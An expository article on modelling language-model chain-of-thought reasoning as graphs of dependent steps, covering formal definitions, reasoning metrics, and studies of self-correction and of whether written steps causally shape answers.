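# Chain-of-Thought Reasoning as a Graph of Dependent Steps, and Whether Iterative Correction Makes Answers More Reliable

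## Chains of thought, steps and revision: the basic notions

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a language model writes before its final answer. Later steps depend on earlier ones. For example, a model might be asked for the profit of a shop that buys 12 boxes of 8 pens at 1 euro a pen and sells three quarters of the pens at 2 euros each. The model first works out that there are 96 pens, then uses that number to calculate both the cost and the number of pens sold. If it writes 92 instead, the cost and the sales will both be wrong, even if it does the remaining sums correctly.

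Researchers model this dependence as a directed acyclic graph, in which the steps are points and an arrow runs from each step to every step that uses it. One way to correct an error is to find the wrong step, redo it and every step that depends on it, and answer again. It is not obvious that repeating this process makes answers more reliable, because a model that rereads its own work can fix a mistake but can also change a correct answer to a wrong one.

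### Writing one token at a time

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, neural networks that pass the text through a fixed stack of layers. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines the writing process as a loop. The model takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. It picks the most probable one, adds it to the end, and runs again on the longer text. Developers often have the model draw a token at random instead, in proportion to the probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different runs.

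The model can't delete a token in this loop, so once it has written "92 pens", it computes every later token with that number in its context. It can correct the error only by writing more text, for example that 12 × 8 is really 96, and it can then use the new number in later steps. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, concluded that models of this kind "have no mechanism to correct their own errors", which was a fair description of the models of 2021.

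### Prompted chains of thought

The term "chain of thought" comes from Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put eight worked examples, with the reasoning written out, before a new question, and the model imitated the format without any retraining. On a benchmark of school word problems, this more than doubled the accuracy of the largest models they tried. But models with well under 100 billion parameters wrote fluent, illogical chains and did worse than when they answered directly.

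Wei and colleagues ran two controls that rule out simple explanations for why a chain of thought helps. In one, the model wrote a row of dots before answering, as many as there were characters in the required equation, so that it had extra tokens without any content. In the other, it gave the answer before the reasoning. Both variants scored about the same as no chain of thought. Cobbe and colleagues had already found something similar with a 6-billion-parameter model. It solved 20.6% of problems when they trained it to write out the solution and 5.2% when they trained it to give only the answer.

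Wei and colleagues also read 50 chains that had led one model to wrong answers. In 46% of them, the reasoning was right apart from a calculation slip, a mixed-up symbol or one missing step. This is encouraging for step-by-step repair, since a single fix might correct such a chain. The other 54% contained a misunderstanding of the problem or incoherent reasoning, which no local fix would correct. The sample is small and comes from one old model, so the exact split isn't very reliable.

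Many of the numbers in this field come from three sets of mathematics problems. GSM8K, which Cobbe and colleagues released, tests basic arithmetic with 8,500 grade-school word problems, similar to the pen problem, that take two to eight steps to solve. MATH, from *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), has 12,500 high-school competition problems in seven subjects. AIME is an invitational exam for strong American high-school students, which the Mathematical Association of America (MAA) describes as 15 questions in three hours, each with a whole number from 0 to 999 as its answer. The usual score on all three depends only on the final answer, so a chain with a wrong step still counts as a success if its final answer is correct.

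### Why written steps allow longer computations

In one pass, a transformer runs a fixed number of layers, and each layer can build only on the layers below it. A pass can therefore do many computations in parallel but only a limited number in sequence, however long the question is. The model can get around this limit by writing an intermediate result into the text, where the next pass can use it.

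Li and colleagues made the idea precise. The depth of the network bounds the number of serial computations it can do without a chain, and writing T steps can raise that number to T. They proved that a transformer with T steps can compute anything that a Boolean circuit with T logic gates can. Such a circuit is a directed acyclic graph, so the theorem can be read fairly literally to mean that the model can write out the value of each gate after the values that the gate depends on. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed that a chain that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length adds little, whereas one that grows in proportion to that length adds real power on sequential problems.

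These are theorems about what some transformer could do, and some rest on standard conjectures in complexity theory. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested trained models. One task amounts to tracking an object through a list of rotations and naming which of 60 possible orientations it ends in. Small transformers that wrote down the orientation after every rotation got every problem right, on lists of up to 128 rotations. When the experimenters replaced the finished chain with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, the level of random guessing. Transformers without a chain could follow only about the first 8 rotations with two layers, 30 with four, and 110 with eight. Chains that skipped some of the intermediate orientations didn't help.

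He and colleagues then tested open reasoning models on AIME and on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. They let each model finish its reasoning, replaced the reasoning with filler and forced an immediate answer. Accuracy dropped by 52 to 82 percentage points. This evidence is a bit weaker than the rotation result, because nobody knows how many of these problems a model could in principle solve in a single pass, and the models had learned to answer after real reasoning, not a page of filler. In a more informative test, the experimenters kept only the first half of one model's reasoning on AIME. The model answered 33% of the problems correctly, and in 38% of cases the kept half already stated the answer. At the end, the model mostly copies its answer from the written reasoning, so a wrong number there can easily make the answer wrong.

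*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports that written steps help on inherently serial tasks but not on tasks that a model can do in parallel. Wei and colleagues had also found little or no benefit on single-step word problems.

### Models that learn to reason at length

A prompted chain of thought follows a format shown by examples in the prompt and is usually a few sentences long. A reasoning model has learned in training to write a long text before it answers, even when the prompt doesn't ask for one. The whole text between the question and the final answer is its *reasoning trace*. The survey *Towards Reasoning Era* (2025) distinguishes long chains from short ones by their deeper reasoning, reflection on earlier steps and exploration of alternatives.

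OpenAI introduced the first widely known model of this type, o1, in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). o1 averaged 74% on the 2024 AIME exams, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI wrote that o1 "learns to recognize and correct its mistakes", but gave no figure for how often the model does so.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published its training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question, the model wrote 16 traces. A program rewarded each trace for a correct final answer and for keeping the reasoning between the proper markers, but nobody graded the steps. Training then made traces that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. A trace that goes wrong, notices and recovers gets the same reward as one that never went wrong, so training encourages recovery if recovery works. During training, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%,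 the traces grew steadily longer, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent in them. The increase in "wait" shows that the model had started to reopen its earlier steps, but not that those steps were wrong or that the new versions were better.

The same model's score rose to 86.7% with a *majority vote*, which means sampling several independent answers and keeping the most frequent one. This gain involves no correction, so any method of revision has to be compared with it.

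Models like these now solve nearly all the problems in the benchmarks. OpenAI noted in 2024 that GSM8K and MATH no longer distinguished the best models from one another. Vals AI's *AIME*, a public leaderboard, stopped testing new models after the best score reached 98.13% in April 2026. Experiments on correction that use these problems mostly concern older or smaller models, because the newest ones give hardly any wrong answers to correct.

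### The pen problem as a graph

*Demystifying Chains, Trees, and Graphs of Thoughts* (Besta, Memedi and colleagues, 2024) describes a range of prompting methods in one notation, with a node for each unit of reasoning and an edge for each dependency. The unit used here is the *step*, which is one stated conclusion in a written chain of reasoning, together with the inference that leads to it. The pen problem takes five steps.

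| Step | Conclusion | Inference | Earlier steps it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| n1 | 96 pens | 12 × 8 | none |
| n2 | cost: 96 euros | 96 × 1 | n1 |
| n3 | 72 pens sold | three quarters of 96 | n1 |
| n4 | revenue: 144 euros | 72 × 2 | n3 |
| n5 | profit: 48 euros | 144 − 96 | n2 and n4 |

A directed graph is a set of nodes with arrows, or edges, between some of them. In a *dependency graph*, the nodes are steps, and each edge runs from a step to a step that uses it. Here the edges are n1→n2, n1→n3, n3→n4, n2→n5 and n4→n5. A step's *parents* are the steps it uses directly, so n5 has the parents n2 and n4. Its *ancestors* are its parents, their parents, and so on, so n4 has the ancestors n3 and n1. Its *descendants* are the steps that use it, directly or indirectly, so n3 has the descendants n4 and n5. The cost (n2) and the revenue (n4) are neither ancestor nor descendant of each other, so a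 mistake in one does not affect the other.

The graph is acyclic, meaning no path along the arrows leads back to its starting point. In circular reasoning, a step would be its own ancestor. Besta and colleagues treat a rewritten passage as a new node, with an arrow from the old version to the new one, so revision doesn't create a cycle.

A topological order lists the steps so that each comes after all its parents. The pen problem has three such orders, because the model can work out the cost before the number sold, after it, or after the revenue. The text of a chain is always a single sequence, which doesn't show which earlier steps a given step used. In the sequence n1, n2, n3, for example, the number of pens sold comes after the cost but doesn't depend on it.

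In a tree, every node except the root has exactly one parent, so only one route leads from the root to any other node. In the pen problem, n1 feeds both n2 and n3, and the two branches meet again at n5. The count of pens therefore reaches the profit by two routes, so the graph is not a tree. After correcting n1, a model has to update both branches. If it updates the revenue but not the cost, the profit will still be wrong.

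### A round of revision

Suppose the model gets n3 wrong and writes that the shop sold 70 pens. It then calculates a revenue of 140 euros and a profit of 44 euros. One round of revision begins with a check for errors. If there is one, the model or another checker locates it, in this case at n3, and the model revises n3 to 72. The model then answers again by recomputing the descendants n4 and n5, leaving n1 and n2 unchanged.

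Experiments are usually cruder than this. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used three prompts. The model first answered a question, then reviewed its answer and reported any problems, and finally answered the question again with the review available. In this setup, the model checks for errors and locates them together, and it is free to rewrite steps that were correct.

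The most important difference between kinds of revision is where the information about the error comes from. In *unaided revision*, which Huang and colleagues call intrinsic self-correction, the same model rereads its work without new information about whether the answer is right. *Outside feedback* comes from another source, such as a program that runs the code, a proof checker or a separate verifier model. *Oracle feedback* uses the known correct answer or the known location of the error. It exists only in experiments, because someone who already has the answer doesn't need the model to find it.

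Mixing these up has caused confusion. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, then a current OpenAI model, up to two rounds of revision on GSM8K. When they used the correct answers to stop revision as soon as the model was right, accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. When the model had to decide for itself whether to stop, accuracy fell to 74.7%. The rise in the first case isn't by itself evidence of self-correction. Right answers were never revised, so the score couldn't fall, and even random guessing would have raised it somewhat.

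Without an oracle, the effect of revision on accuracy depends on two rates. The *recovery rate* is the share of initially wrong answers that a round makes right, and the *harm rate* is the share of initially right answers that it makes wrong. If a model starts with 70 right answers out of 100, then corrects ten wrong answers and makes ten right ones wrong, its accuracy stays at 70% even though twenty answers have changed. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time, and when it switched, it more often made a right answer wrong than corrected a wrong one. But GPT-3.5 predates the training that rewards recovery within a long trace, and it had no outside check on its answers.

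## Formal definitions of a reasoning graph

The five-node graph of the pen problem has no nodes for the numbers in the question, and it doesn't show how to represent a step that doesn't contribute to the answer or a step that the model rewrites. Researchers treat these numbers and steps differently depending on whether they want to describe an algorithm, a written solution or a search. In some definitions an arrow means that one step uses another, and in others it means only that one step comes after another.

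### The graph of an algorithm

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, wanted to measure how complex a task is, so they defined a graph that doesn't depend on any language model. They start from a deterministic algorithm and an input. The *computation graph* has one node for every value that the algorithm handles when it runs on that input. Source nodes, which have no parents, hold the input. Every other node v has parents u1, …, uj and gets its value s(v) from them by a single operation f:

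s(v) = f(s(u1), …, s(uj))

The operation must come from a fixed list of primitives, such as multiplying two digits or carrying a one. A single final node holds the output.

For the pen problem, let the primitives be multiplication and subtraction. The question gives five numbers (12 boxes, 8 pens, 1 euro, three quarters and 2 euros), so the computation graph has ten nodes instead of the five in the earlier table. A node's layer is the length of the longest path to it from a source, and the *reasoning depth* is the highest layer in the graph. The count of pens (n1) is in layer 1, the cost (n2) and the number sold (n3) are in layer 2, the revenue (n4) is in layer 3 and the profit (n5) is in layer 4, so the depth is 4. *Average parallelism* is the number of nodes divided by the depth, here 10 / 4 = 2.5. It is high when a problem has many parts that don't depend on one another.

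Dziri and colleagues define *width* as the mode of the nodes' shortest distances to a source. In the pen problem, five nodes are at distance 0, four at distance 1 and one at distance 2, so the mode is 0. But they want width to measure how many values a solver must keep track of at once, so they presumably mean the number of nodes at the most common distance, which is 5.

Other papers define depth differently. *LLMs Think with DAGs* (2026) defines a node's depth as the length of the longest path from that node to the answer, so the first step of a long solution is the deepest. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) uses the shortest path from the problem to the answer. In the pen problem, the longest path from n1 to n5 runs through the sales and has three edges, while the shortest runs through the cost and has two. Depth figures from different papers are therefore comparable only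 if the papers define depth the same way.

A model can write only one node at a time, so the written version of a computation graph has to follow a topological order. Dziri and colleagues wrote graphs out this way to train and prompt GPT-3 and other models of the time, whose accuracy fell towards zero as the graphs grew. *Optimising Metamath Proofs for Human Working Memory* (2026) likewise defines a formal proof as a directed acyclic graph of inferences with a single sink. The same proof can usually be written in several valid orders.

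A computation graph describes one algorithm, and a problem can often be solved by many. A model could solve the pen problem by noting that each pen bought brings in 1.50 euros on average, for a profit of 50 cents, and multiplying that profit by 96 to get the same answer of 48 euros. A wrong count of pens would affect all four later steps in the first graph but only the last step in this one. A computation graph also contains only correct values, because the algorithm makes no mistakes. It is therefore useful for checking a model's work, but it can't represent the detours and errors in what the model actually wrote.

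### The graph of a written solution

*DAG-Math* (Zhang, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2026) defines a graph for solutions that a model writes itself. Each node is the conclusion of a step, and the edges leading into it represent that step's inference. Each problem has one large graph of the conclusions the model might reach, including wrong ones. Its *source nodes* come straight from the question, its *sink nodes* are final answers, right or wrong, and all other nodes are *intermediate*.

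Zhang and colleagues use an example problem that asks for how many integers k between −300 and 300 the equation 2 log(x − 1) = log k has exactly one real solution. They sampled four responses from a small Llama model and combined them into a graph of eleven nodes. The responses agree up to x = 1 ± √k. One node then applies the condition x > 1, which leaves only 1 + √k and leads to the correct answer, 300. Another node keeps both values of x and leads to the incorrect answer 0.

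A trace is a sequence of steps from this graph. The model may write each step only once, and only after it has written all of that step's parents. The trace ends when it reaches a sink. In the five-node pen graph, these rules allow exactly the three topological orders. Real models sometimes skip a necessary step or guess, but this idealised process gives such traces a probability of zero.

Zhang and colleagues then consider the graph of a single trace, which contains only the steps the model wrote. This graph is *logically closed* if every step except the final answer has at least one outgoing edge, meaning that some later step uses it. In a finite acyclic graph, following the arrows from any step eventually leads to a node with no outgoing edges, and in a closed graph the only such node is the answer. Closure therefore means that every other step is an ancestor of the answer.

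A trace counts as *perfect reasoning* if it is logically closed and its answer is correct. The *perfect reasoning rate* (PRR) is the probability that a trace meets both conditions. The estimate from N sampled traces is the fraction that are perfect. PRR can't exceed ordinary accuracy, because every perfect trace has a correct answer.

Zhang and colleagues had models convert known solutions of competition problems into closed graphs, and kept 2,894 of them. Harder problems gave larger and sparser graphs. At every level of difficulty, the average step had about 1.3 incoming and 1.3 outgoing edges, but a few key steps fed many others, and this concentration was greater in harder problems. The collection is somewhat selective because they discarded problems for which no version passed their checks, keeping 96% of the easiest problems and 77% of the hardest.

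### The two-chain example

Zhang and colleagues use a toy graph to show how accuracy and PRR can differ. Two chains of steps start from a common source, one ending in the right answer and the other in a wrong one. At each point, the model picks the next step from one of the two chains, each with probability 1/2.

The result depends on how one counts. Let the source be node 1 and let each chain continue through nodes 2 to L, so that a chain has L − 1 nodes after the source. A perfect trace must pick the correct chain at each of these L − 1 choices, and therefore

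PRR = (1/2)^(L−1),

which is the formula in the paper. If L counted only the nodes after the source, the exponent would be L.

For L = 3, the correct chain is 1, 2, 3 and the wrong one is 1, 2′, 3′. The model writes 1, 2, 3, the only perfect trace, with probability 1/4. It can also reach the right answer by 1, 2, 2′, 3 or 1, 2′, 2, 3, each with probability 1/8, but these traces aren't perfect because 2′ is unused. The accuracy is therefore 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/2. By symmetry it is 1/2 for any L, while the PRR falls to 1/1,024 at L = 11.

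This is an extreme case, because real models don't toss a coin after each step. Suppose the model picks its first chain at random but then continues the chain it is on with probability 0.95. With L = 11, the PRR is 0.5 × 0.95⁹, or about 32%, and accuracy is still 50%. The PRR still decays exponentially with chain length, but the decay can be mild over realistic lengths.

### What five models scored

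In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave five models four worked examples of a fixed format, in which each step gives its justification, lists by number the steps it uses, and states its conclusion. The models therefore supplied the graph's edges themselves. Each model wrote 32 traces per problem on three 2025 competitions, including AIME.

| Model | Correct | Perfect | Perfect as a share of correct |
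|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 52.4% | 17.0% | 32% |
| Qwen3-30B | 43.1% | 15.8% | 37% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 37.4% | 15.9% | 43% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.5% | 20.9% | 69% |
| GPT-4.1 | 26.5% | 16.8% | 63% |

Accuracy varies by a factor of two across the five models, while the perfect rate hardly varies. The model with the best perfect rate ranks fourth in accuracy. Zhang and colleagues conclude that exploration raises accuracy, whereas the ability to reason without detours is about the same in all five models. Sampling noise doesn't explain the gap between accuracy and the perfect rate. When they raised the number of traces to 128 per problem, the gap for Gemini-2.5-Flash was 36.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 34.7 to 37.8).

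They also ran Gemini-2.5-Flash in its thinking mode. Accuracy rose to 64.0% and the perfect rate to 35.9%, so more than half of the correct solutions were now perfect. But the score covers only the final solution, not the thinking. A model that tries three methods before finding one that works gets a perfect score if the failed attempts stay in its thinking, but not if they appear in the solution, so the higher perfect rate may partly reflect tidier write-ups.

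### Unused steps are not false steps

Suppose a model solving the pen problem notes correctly, after n3, that 24 pens are left over, but no later step depends on this. The trace reaches the right profit by valid steps, yet it isn't logically closed, so it counts as imperfect. Harmless remarks and exploration therefore lower PRR, as muddled reasoning does.

In one of the paper's examples, Gemini-2.5-Flash solved a geometry problem from AIME 2025 in 33 steps, eight of which had no outgoing edge. Two restated the order of points along the sides of a triangle, which the model later relied on without citing those steps. Four were comments on earlier steps. The other two gave the areas of two triangles for a method the model then dropped in favour of coordinates. None of the eight was an error, and the dropped method would have led to the same answer.

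PRR can also miss errors. Zhang and colleagues assume that each step is correct, and leave detecting false steps to algebra software or to models trained to grade steps. If a model calculated a cost of 98 euros and a revenue of 146 euros, the two mistakes would cancel, and the profit would still be 48 euros. The trace would count as perfect because every step feeds the answer. The metric is still reasonable to use because a model that moves between a right and a wrong chain, as in the toy example, gets some of its correct answers by luck, and ordinary accuracy doesn't reveal that.

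In practice, a bigger problem may be that closure depends on every edge, so one missing citation can cause a perfect trace to be counted as imperfect. GPT-4.1's perfect rate on AIME 2025 was 16.8% when it listed its own dependencies, 14.7% when a Gemini model identified them for the same kind of text, and 11.4% when OpenAI's o4-mini did. For ordinary solutions without the special format, the three figures were 10.4%, 7.8% and 4.7%. A softer measure, which averages over different limits on the number of unused steps, stayed between 23.8% and 25.5% in all six cases and is probably the better choice.

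The instructions also asked the models to use every step in a later one, which may have encouraged them to invent links. When Zhang and colleagues checked 50 graphs from the collection of closed graphs by hand, the one failure had a similar problem. It linked the statement that a girl plays basketball with her friends to the number of baskets she scores.

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, tested more directly whether unused steps matter. They give each step a minimal set of premises, meaning earlier steps that, together with the question, are enough to derive it, but not if any one of them is removed. The result is a directed hypergraph, in which a single edge can run from several nodes to another. In the pen problem, one edge runs from n2 and n4 to n5, which shows that the profit needs both, whereas two ordinary arrows could also mean that either is enough.

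Liu and colleagues call a step *answer-reaching* if a path leads from it to the answer, and *off-path* otherwise. They measured what share of the models' reliance on earlier text went into off-path steps. Across five models and three datasets, this share had no consistent link with whether the answer was right. When they deleted all off-path steps and had the models answer again, accuracy changed by at most half a percentage point in eight of ten combinations of model and dataset.

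So by the time a model writes its answer, it mostly doesn't need the unused steps. But the deletion test can't show that they were useless earlier, because the model may have found the right path only after trying a wrong one. A careful solver should also double-check the answer, yet that check may count as unused under either definition. If the model confirms the 72 pens by working out that three quarters of 12 boxes is 9 boxes, and 9 × 8 = 72, no later step has to use this result.

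Some unused steps are associated with wrong answers. *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (2025) examined 100 wrong responses and found that both too much and too little branching were strongly associated with failure. In the AIME traces of Gemini-2.5-Flash, the step that fed into the most other steps fed into 8.6 on average when the answer was wrong and 5.5 when it was right. But hard problems cause both branching and mistakes, so this doesn't show that branching causes the mistakes.

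Sorting unused steps by type is more useful. *ARBOR* (2026) distinguishes, among others, rederiving a known result, reasoning from a hypothesis that the model has already rejected, and abandoning a hypothesis that could still lead to a correct solution. The geometry trace seems to fit the last of these types, and the remark about 24 leftover pens seems to fit none of them.

### Trees of solution paths

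*From Reasoning to Super-Intelligence* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2025) models reasoning as a search through a tree. The root is the problem, each leaf is an outcome, and each path from root to leaf is one attempt. Its example is a proof that no whole numbers a, b and c without common factors satisfy a² + b² = 6c². The solver first compares the sizes of the numbers and gets stuck. It returns to the start and looks at remainders after division by 2, where it finds no contradiction, and then after division by 3, where it finds one. The tree has 13 nodes, only six of which lie on the successful path.

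In this model, a partial solution is correct if the solver can still complete it within a length limit. Otherwise, the solver should return to the last point from which it could still finish. Correctness here depends on where a path leads and has little to do with whether its statements are true. For example, everything the solver notes about division by 2 is true, but that branch is a dead end. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua stress that a solver can usually recognise a dead end only after following it for a while.

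The tree represents failed attempts well but repeats results that its branches share. Each node stands for everything written so far, so two texts that contain the same steps in a different order lie on different branches. For the pen problem, a tree of the three step orders has 12 nodes, including three copies of the final profit, while the dependency graph has five.

This also affects correction. Suppose the model writes n1, then a wrong n3 (the number sold), then a correct n2 (the cost). If it backtracks to the point before the error, it discards the cost too, even though the cost doesn't depend on the number sold. The dependency graph shows that the model can keep the cost.

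*GUT* (2026) turns several sampled chains into one graph by merging steps with the same meaning. Its arrows run from each step to the next one in the text, so naive merging can create cycles. For example, if one chain works out the cost and then the number sold, and another does the reverse, the merged graph has arrows in both directions between those two steps. GUT avoids this by merging in a particular order. The problem can't occur when arrows mean "uses", because neither result uses the other.

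Trees remain a natural choice for training a model to search. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) builds trees of partial solutions, uses a program to check the model's attempts, and turns both successful and failed branches into training examples. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) points out that a tree search can delete a failed branch before continuing, whereas current reasoning models keep their failed attempts in the context.

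### Graphs that a program imposes

In *Graph of Thoughts* (Besta, Blach and colleagues, 2023), a program builds the graph while the model works, whereas in the definitions so far, someone draws it afterward or derives it from an algorithm. Each node is a single reply from the model, which can be anything from a list of numbers to a document. An edge from one reply to another means that the program explicitly told the model to use the first in producing the second.

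In Graph of Thoughts, the user writes a fixed plan of operations before the run starts. To sort a long list of digits, for example, the program splits it into shorter lists, then has the model sort each one and merge the results. The merged list has several parents, which a tree doesn't allow. Besta and colleagues report that sorting quality was 62% higher than with a tree-based method, at a cost more than 31% lower. Much of the improvement may come from the user already knowing a good way to divide the task.

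An edge imposed by a program is more certain than one that a parser infers from finished text, because the program's log records what the model received. If the program also keeps all other replies out of the prompt, the absence of an edge is certain too. Even then, the log records only what was available to the model, so it can't establish whether the graph matches the model's own computation. A free-form chain of thought has no step-level log, so its edges are always an interpretation.

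### A loop in a graph without cycles

Besta and colleagues represent the improvement of a reply as an arrow from a node to itself. This loop is shorthand for running the same operation again. Each run produces a new text, which can be its own node, as in the later survey by Besta and colleagues. The loop is therefore compatible with a requirement that reasoning graphs be acyclic.

Zhang, Yuan and Yao (2024), in *On the Diagram of Thought*, add a node for the criticism that prompts the revision. A single model switches between proposing a step, criticising it and summarising the result. Each new node gets a higher number than all earlier ones, and edges run only from lower to higher numbers, so the graph cannot contain a cycle. Each criticism has an incoming edge from the step it concerns. A rejected step stays in the record, labelled "invalidated", and the model can write a repaired step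 with an incoming edge from the criticism.

In the earlier case of the 70 pens and the profit of 44 euros, the model now writes a criticism, c, stating that three quarters of 96 is 72. It then writes the corrected step n3′, a new revenue n4′ and a new profit n5′, so the graph grows from five nodes to nine. The correction follows the path n3 → c → n3′, and the old cost, n2, has arrows to both the old and the new profit. Further rounds of revision would add nodes in the same way, and no arrow would ever point back to an earlier node.

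The arrows now have two meanings. Some show that a step follows logically from another, as the new figure of 72 follows from the 96 pens in n1. Others show what led the model to write a step, as a criticism of n3 led it to write the new figure. If both kinds counted as logical dependence, the wrong step n3 would be an ancestor of its own correction, which would make the correction suspect. Diagram of Thought therefore treats the arrow to a repair as a record of origin only, unless a separate check certifies a logical link.

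Revision also conflicts with logical closeness. After the repair, the old profit of 44 euros is still in the text but nothing uses it, so the trace isn't closed. In DAG-Math's process, a trace also ends at its first final answer, so it can't include a later correction. This is one reason to apply PRR only to the finished solution, and it means the metric can't measure how well a model corrects itself.

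In Diagram of Thought, "validated" means only that the same model approved the step, unless an external solver checks it, and the label is permanent. A mistaken criticism can just as easily replace 72 with 70, and the resulting graph would have the same shape as one produced by a correct criticism.

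## Whether the written graph matches what the model computes

A graph of a reasoning trace can describe one of three things. A *task graph* shows what a correct solution logically requires, as in the computation graphs of Dziri and colleagues. A *text graph* shows which earlier steps a reader would cite to justify each written step, as in DAG-Math. A *causal graph* shows which earlier text changes what the model writes next. Correction depends on the causal graph, because editing a step doesn't help if the model would write the same answer anyway.

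Suppose that in the pen problem the model writes that the shop sold 70 pens and then gives the revenue as 144 euros. The revenue logically depends on the number sold, so a reader would draw an arrow from the number sold to the revenue. But at 2 euros each, 70 pens bring in 140 euros, so the model can't have got 144 from the 70 it had just written. It presumably worked out the correct 72 again without writing it down, and the wrong step had no effect.

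### Answers that ignore a wrong step

This is common on easy problems. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that Google's Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly in at least three steps. They changed one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue from there. The questions came from GSM8K, MMLU (a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks).

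| Benchmark | Accuracy before any change | Ignored the change | Openly corrected it | Followed it to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BBH | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The last column is the most reliable. When two people labelled 500 continuations, their consensus matched the paper's labels 96% of the time on whether the model had followed the error, but only 76% on all three outcomes. Most disagreements were cases that the paper labelled as open correction and the people didn't.

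Jia and Mu attribute the pattern to difficulty. Altered numbers led to wrong answers in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, but in 64.5% on BBH's multistep arithmetic. But the type of alteration probably matters more than they suggest, because misleading sentences led to wrong answers at most 24% of the time on the same arithmetic problems.

He and colleagues, by contrast, found that accuracy collapsed when they replaced the whole chain with filler. Jia and Mu left the question and the earlier steps in place, so the model could easily redo a short calculation. Accuracy can therefore depend on the chain as a whole without depending on any particular number in it.

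### Extracting dependencies from the text

Researchers usually draw a text graph by having a second model list each step's direct premises. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) gives GPT-5 the question, the solution so far and the next step, and has it list the earlier steps that the next one directly relies on. The listed steps should be enough to verify the next one.

The wording of such prompts affects the graph. To build their hypergraphs, Liu and colleagues tell the extractor to leave out any premise a step doesn't need. The prompt in *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) includes an example that also lists a premise's own premise. In the pen problem, the revenue (n4) would have only the number sold (n3) as a parent under the first prompt, but might also have the count of pens (n1) under the second. The second prompt also tells the extractor to make sure that a path leads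 from earlier sentences to the answer, which makes unused steps harder to detect.

The graph also depends on whether the extractor considers all earlier steps at once or one pair at a time. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) reports that the pairwise method produced more false premises on GSM8K. An extra premise does little harm there, but a missing one can make a step impossible to verify. During correction, a missing arrow could also leave a step with a value based on an old error.

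Current extractors agree fairly well with one another. When Liu and colleagues gave three recent models the same traces and prompt, only about 5% to 8% of the arrows in one model's graphs had no counterpart in another's. But the models could make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't show that the graphs are accurate.

Comparisons with human judgments are still small. In *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), a small Llama model classified the relation between pairs of steps. Its labels matched the majority view of two people and a Claude model on 85.3% of 95 pairs. The majority saw a link in three of the 19 pairs that Llama labeled unrelated. A trace of 60 steps has 1,770 pairs, most of them presumably unrelated, so even a low rate of such misses could leave many arrows out of the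 graph.

In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), two members of a laboratory independently annotated 48 traces with 334 steps in total. They agreed on where the first error was, or that there was none, in 41 traces. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.65 for unsupported premises, 0.73 for invalid inferences and 0.86 for the reuse of an earlier error.

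This is decent evidence that people can locate a first error consistently once someone has divided the trace into steps. As Yu and colleagues note, it doesn't validate the dependency graph. Two people can agree that step 3 is wrong and still disagree about which later steps depend on it. Even a graph that everyone accepts describes only the written text, not the model's computation.

### Deleting and resampling steps

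Finding causal arrows requires an intervention. The simplest is to delete a step and see whether the answer changes, but the answer often stays the same even when the step is important. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, attribute this to redundancy, because the model can recover the answer from other steps. So when the answer doesn't change, the model may not use the step at all, or it may have the same information elsewhere.

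Resampling leaves the earlier text alone and has the model continue many times from just before a step and from just after it. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, define a step's *advantage* as

A = Q − V,

where V is the probability of reaching a given answer from just before the step, and Q is the probability from just after it. They estimated each probability from 50 continuations. In one geometry trace, a sentence suggesting an error in the problem setup had no effect on the probability of the model's eventual answer. A similar sentence suggesting an error in the coordinates of point A raised it from about 52% to 94%.

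Such turning points were rare, at around 2% of steps for a small Qwen model. Other language models had trouble identifying them from the text. The best judge without special training scored about a ninth of the maximum possible given the noise in the estimates. Training helped a lot on traces with wrong answers but much less on traces with correct answers.

However, a step can be logically necessary and still have no advantage. A strong model would write "96 pens" on nearly every attempt at the pen problem, so the advantage of n1 is about zero, but replacing 96 with 92 could still make every later step wrong. Resampling identifies the steps where the outcome was still uncertain. Correction requires knowing how an error in one step affects the rest, and an alteration test like Jia and Mu's comes closer to measuring that.

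Bogdan and colleagues partly address this problem by keeping only replacement sentences that differ in meaning from the original. They studied 20 traces from one 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten MATH problems. They measured a sentence's importance by how much the distribution of the model's answers changed when a different sentence replaced it, using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier result mattered most, while calculations mattered less, probably because the plan often determined them.

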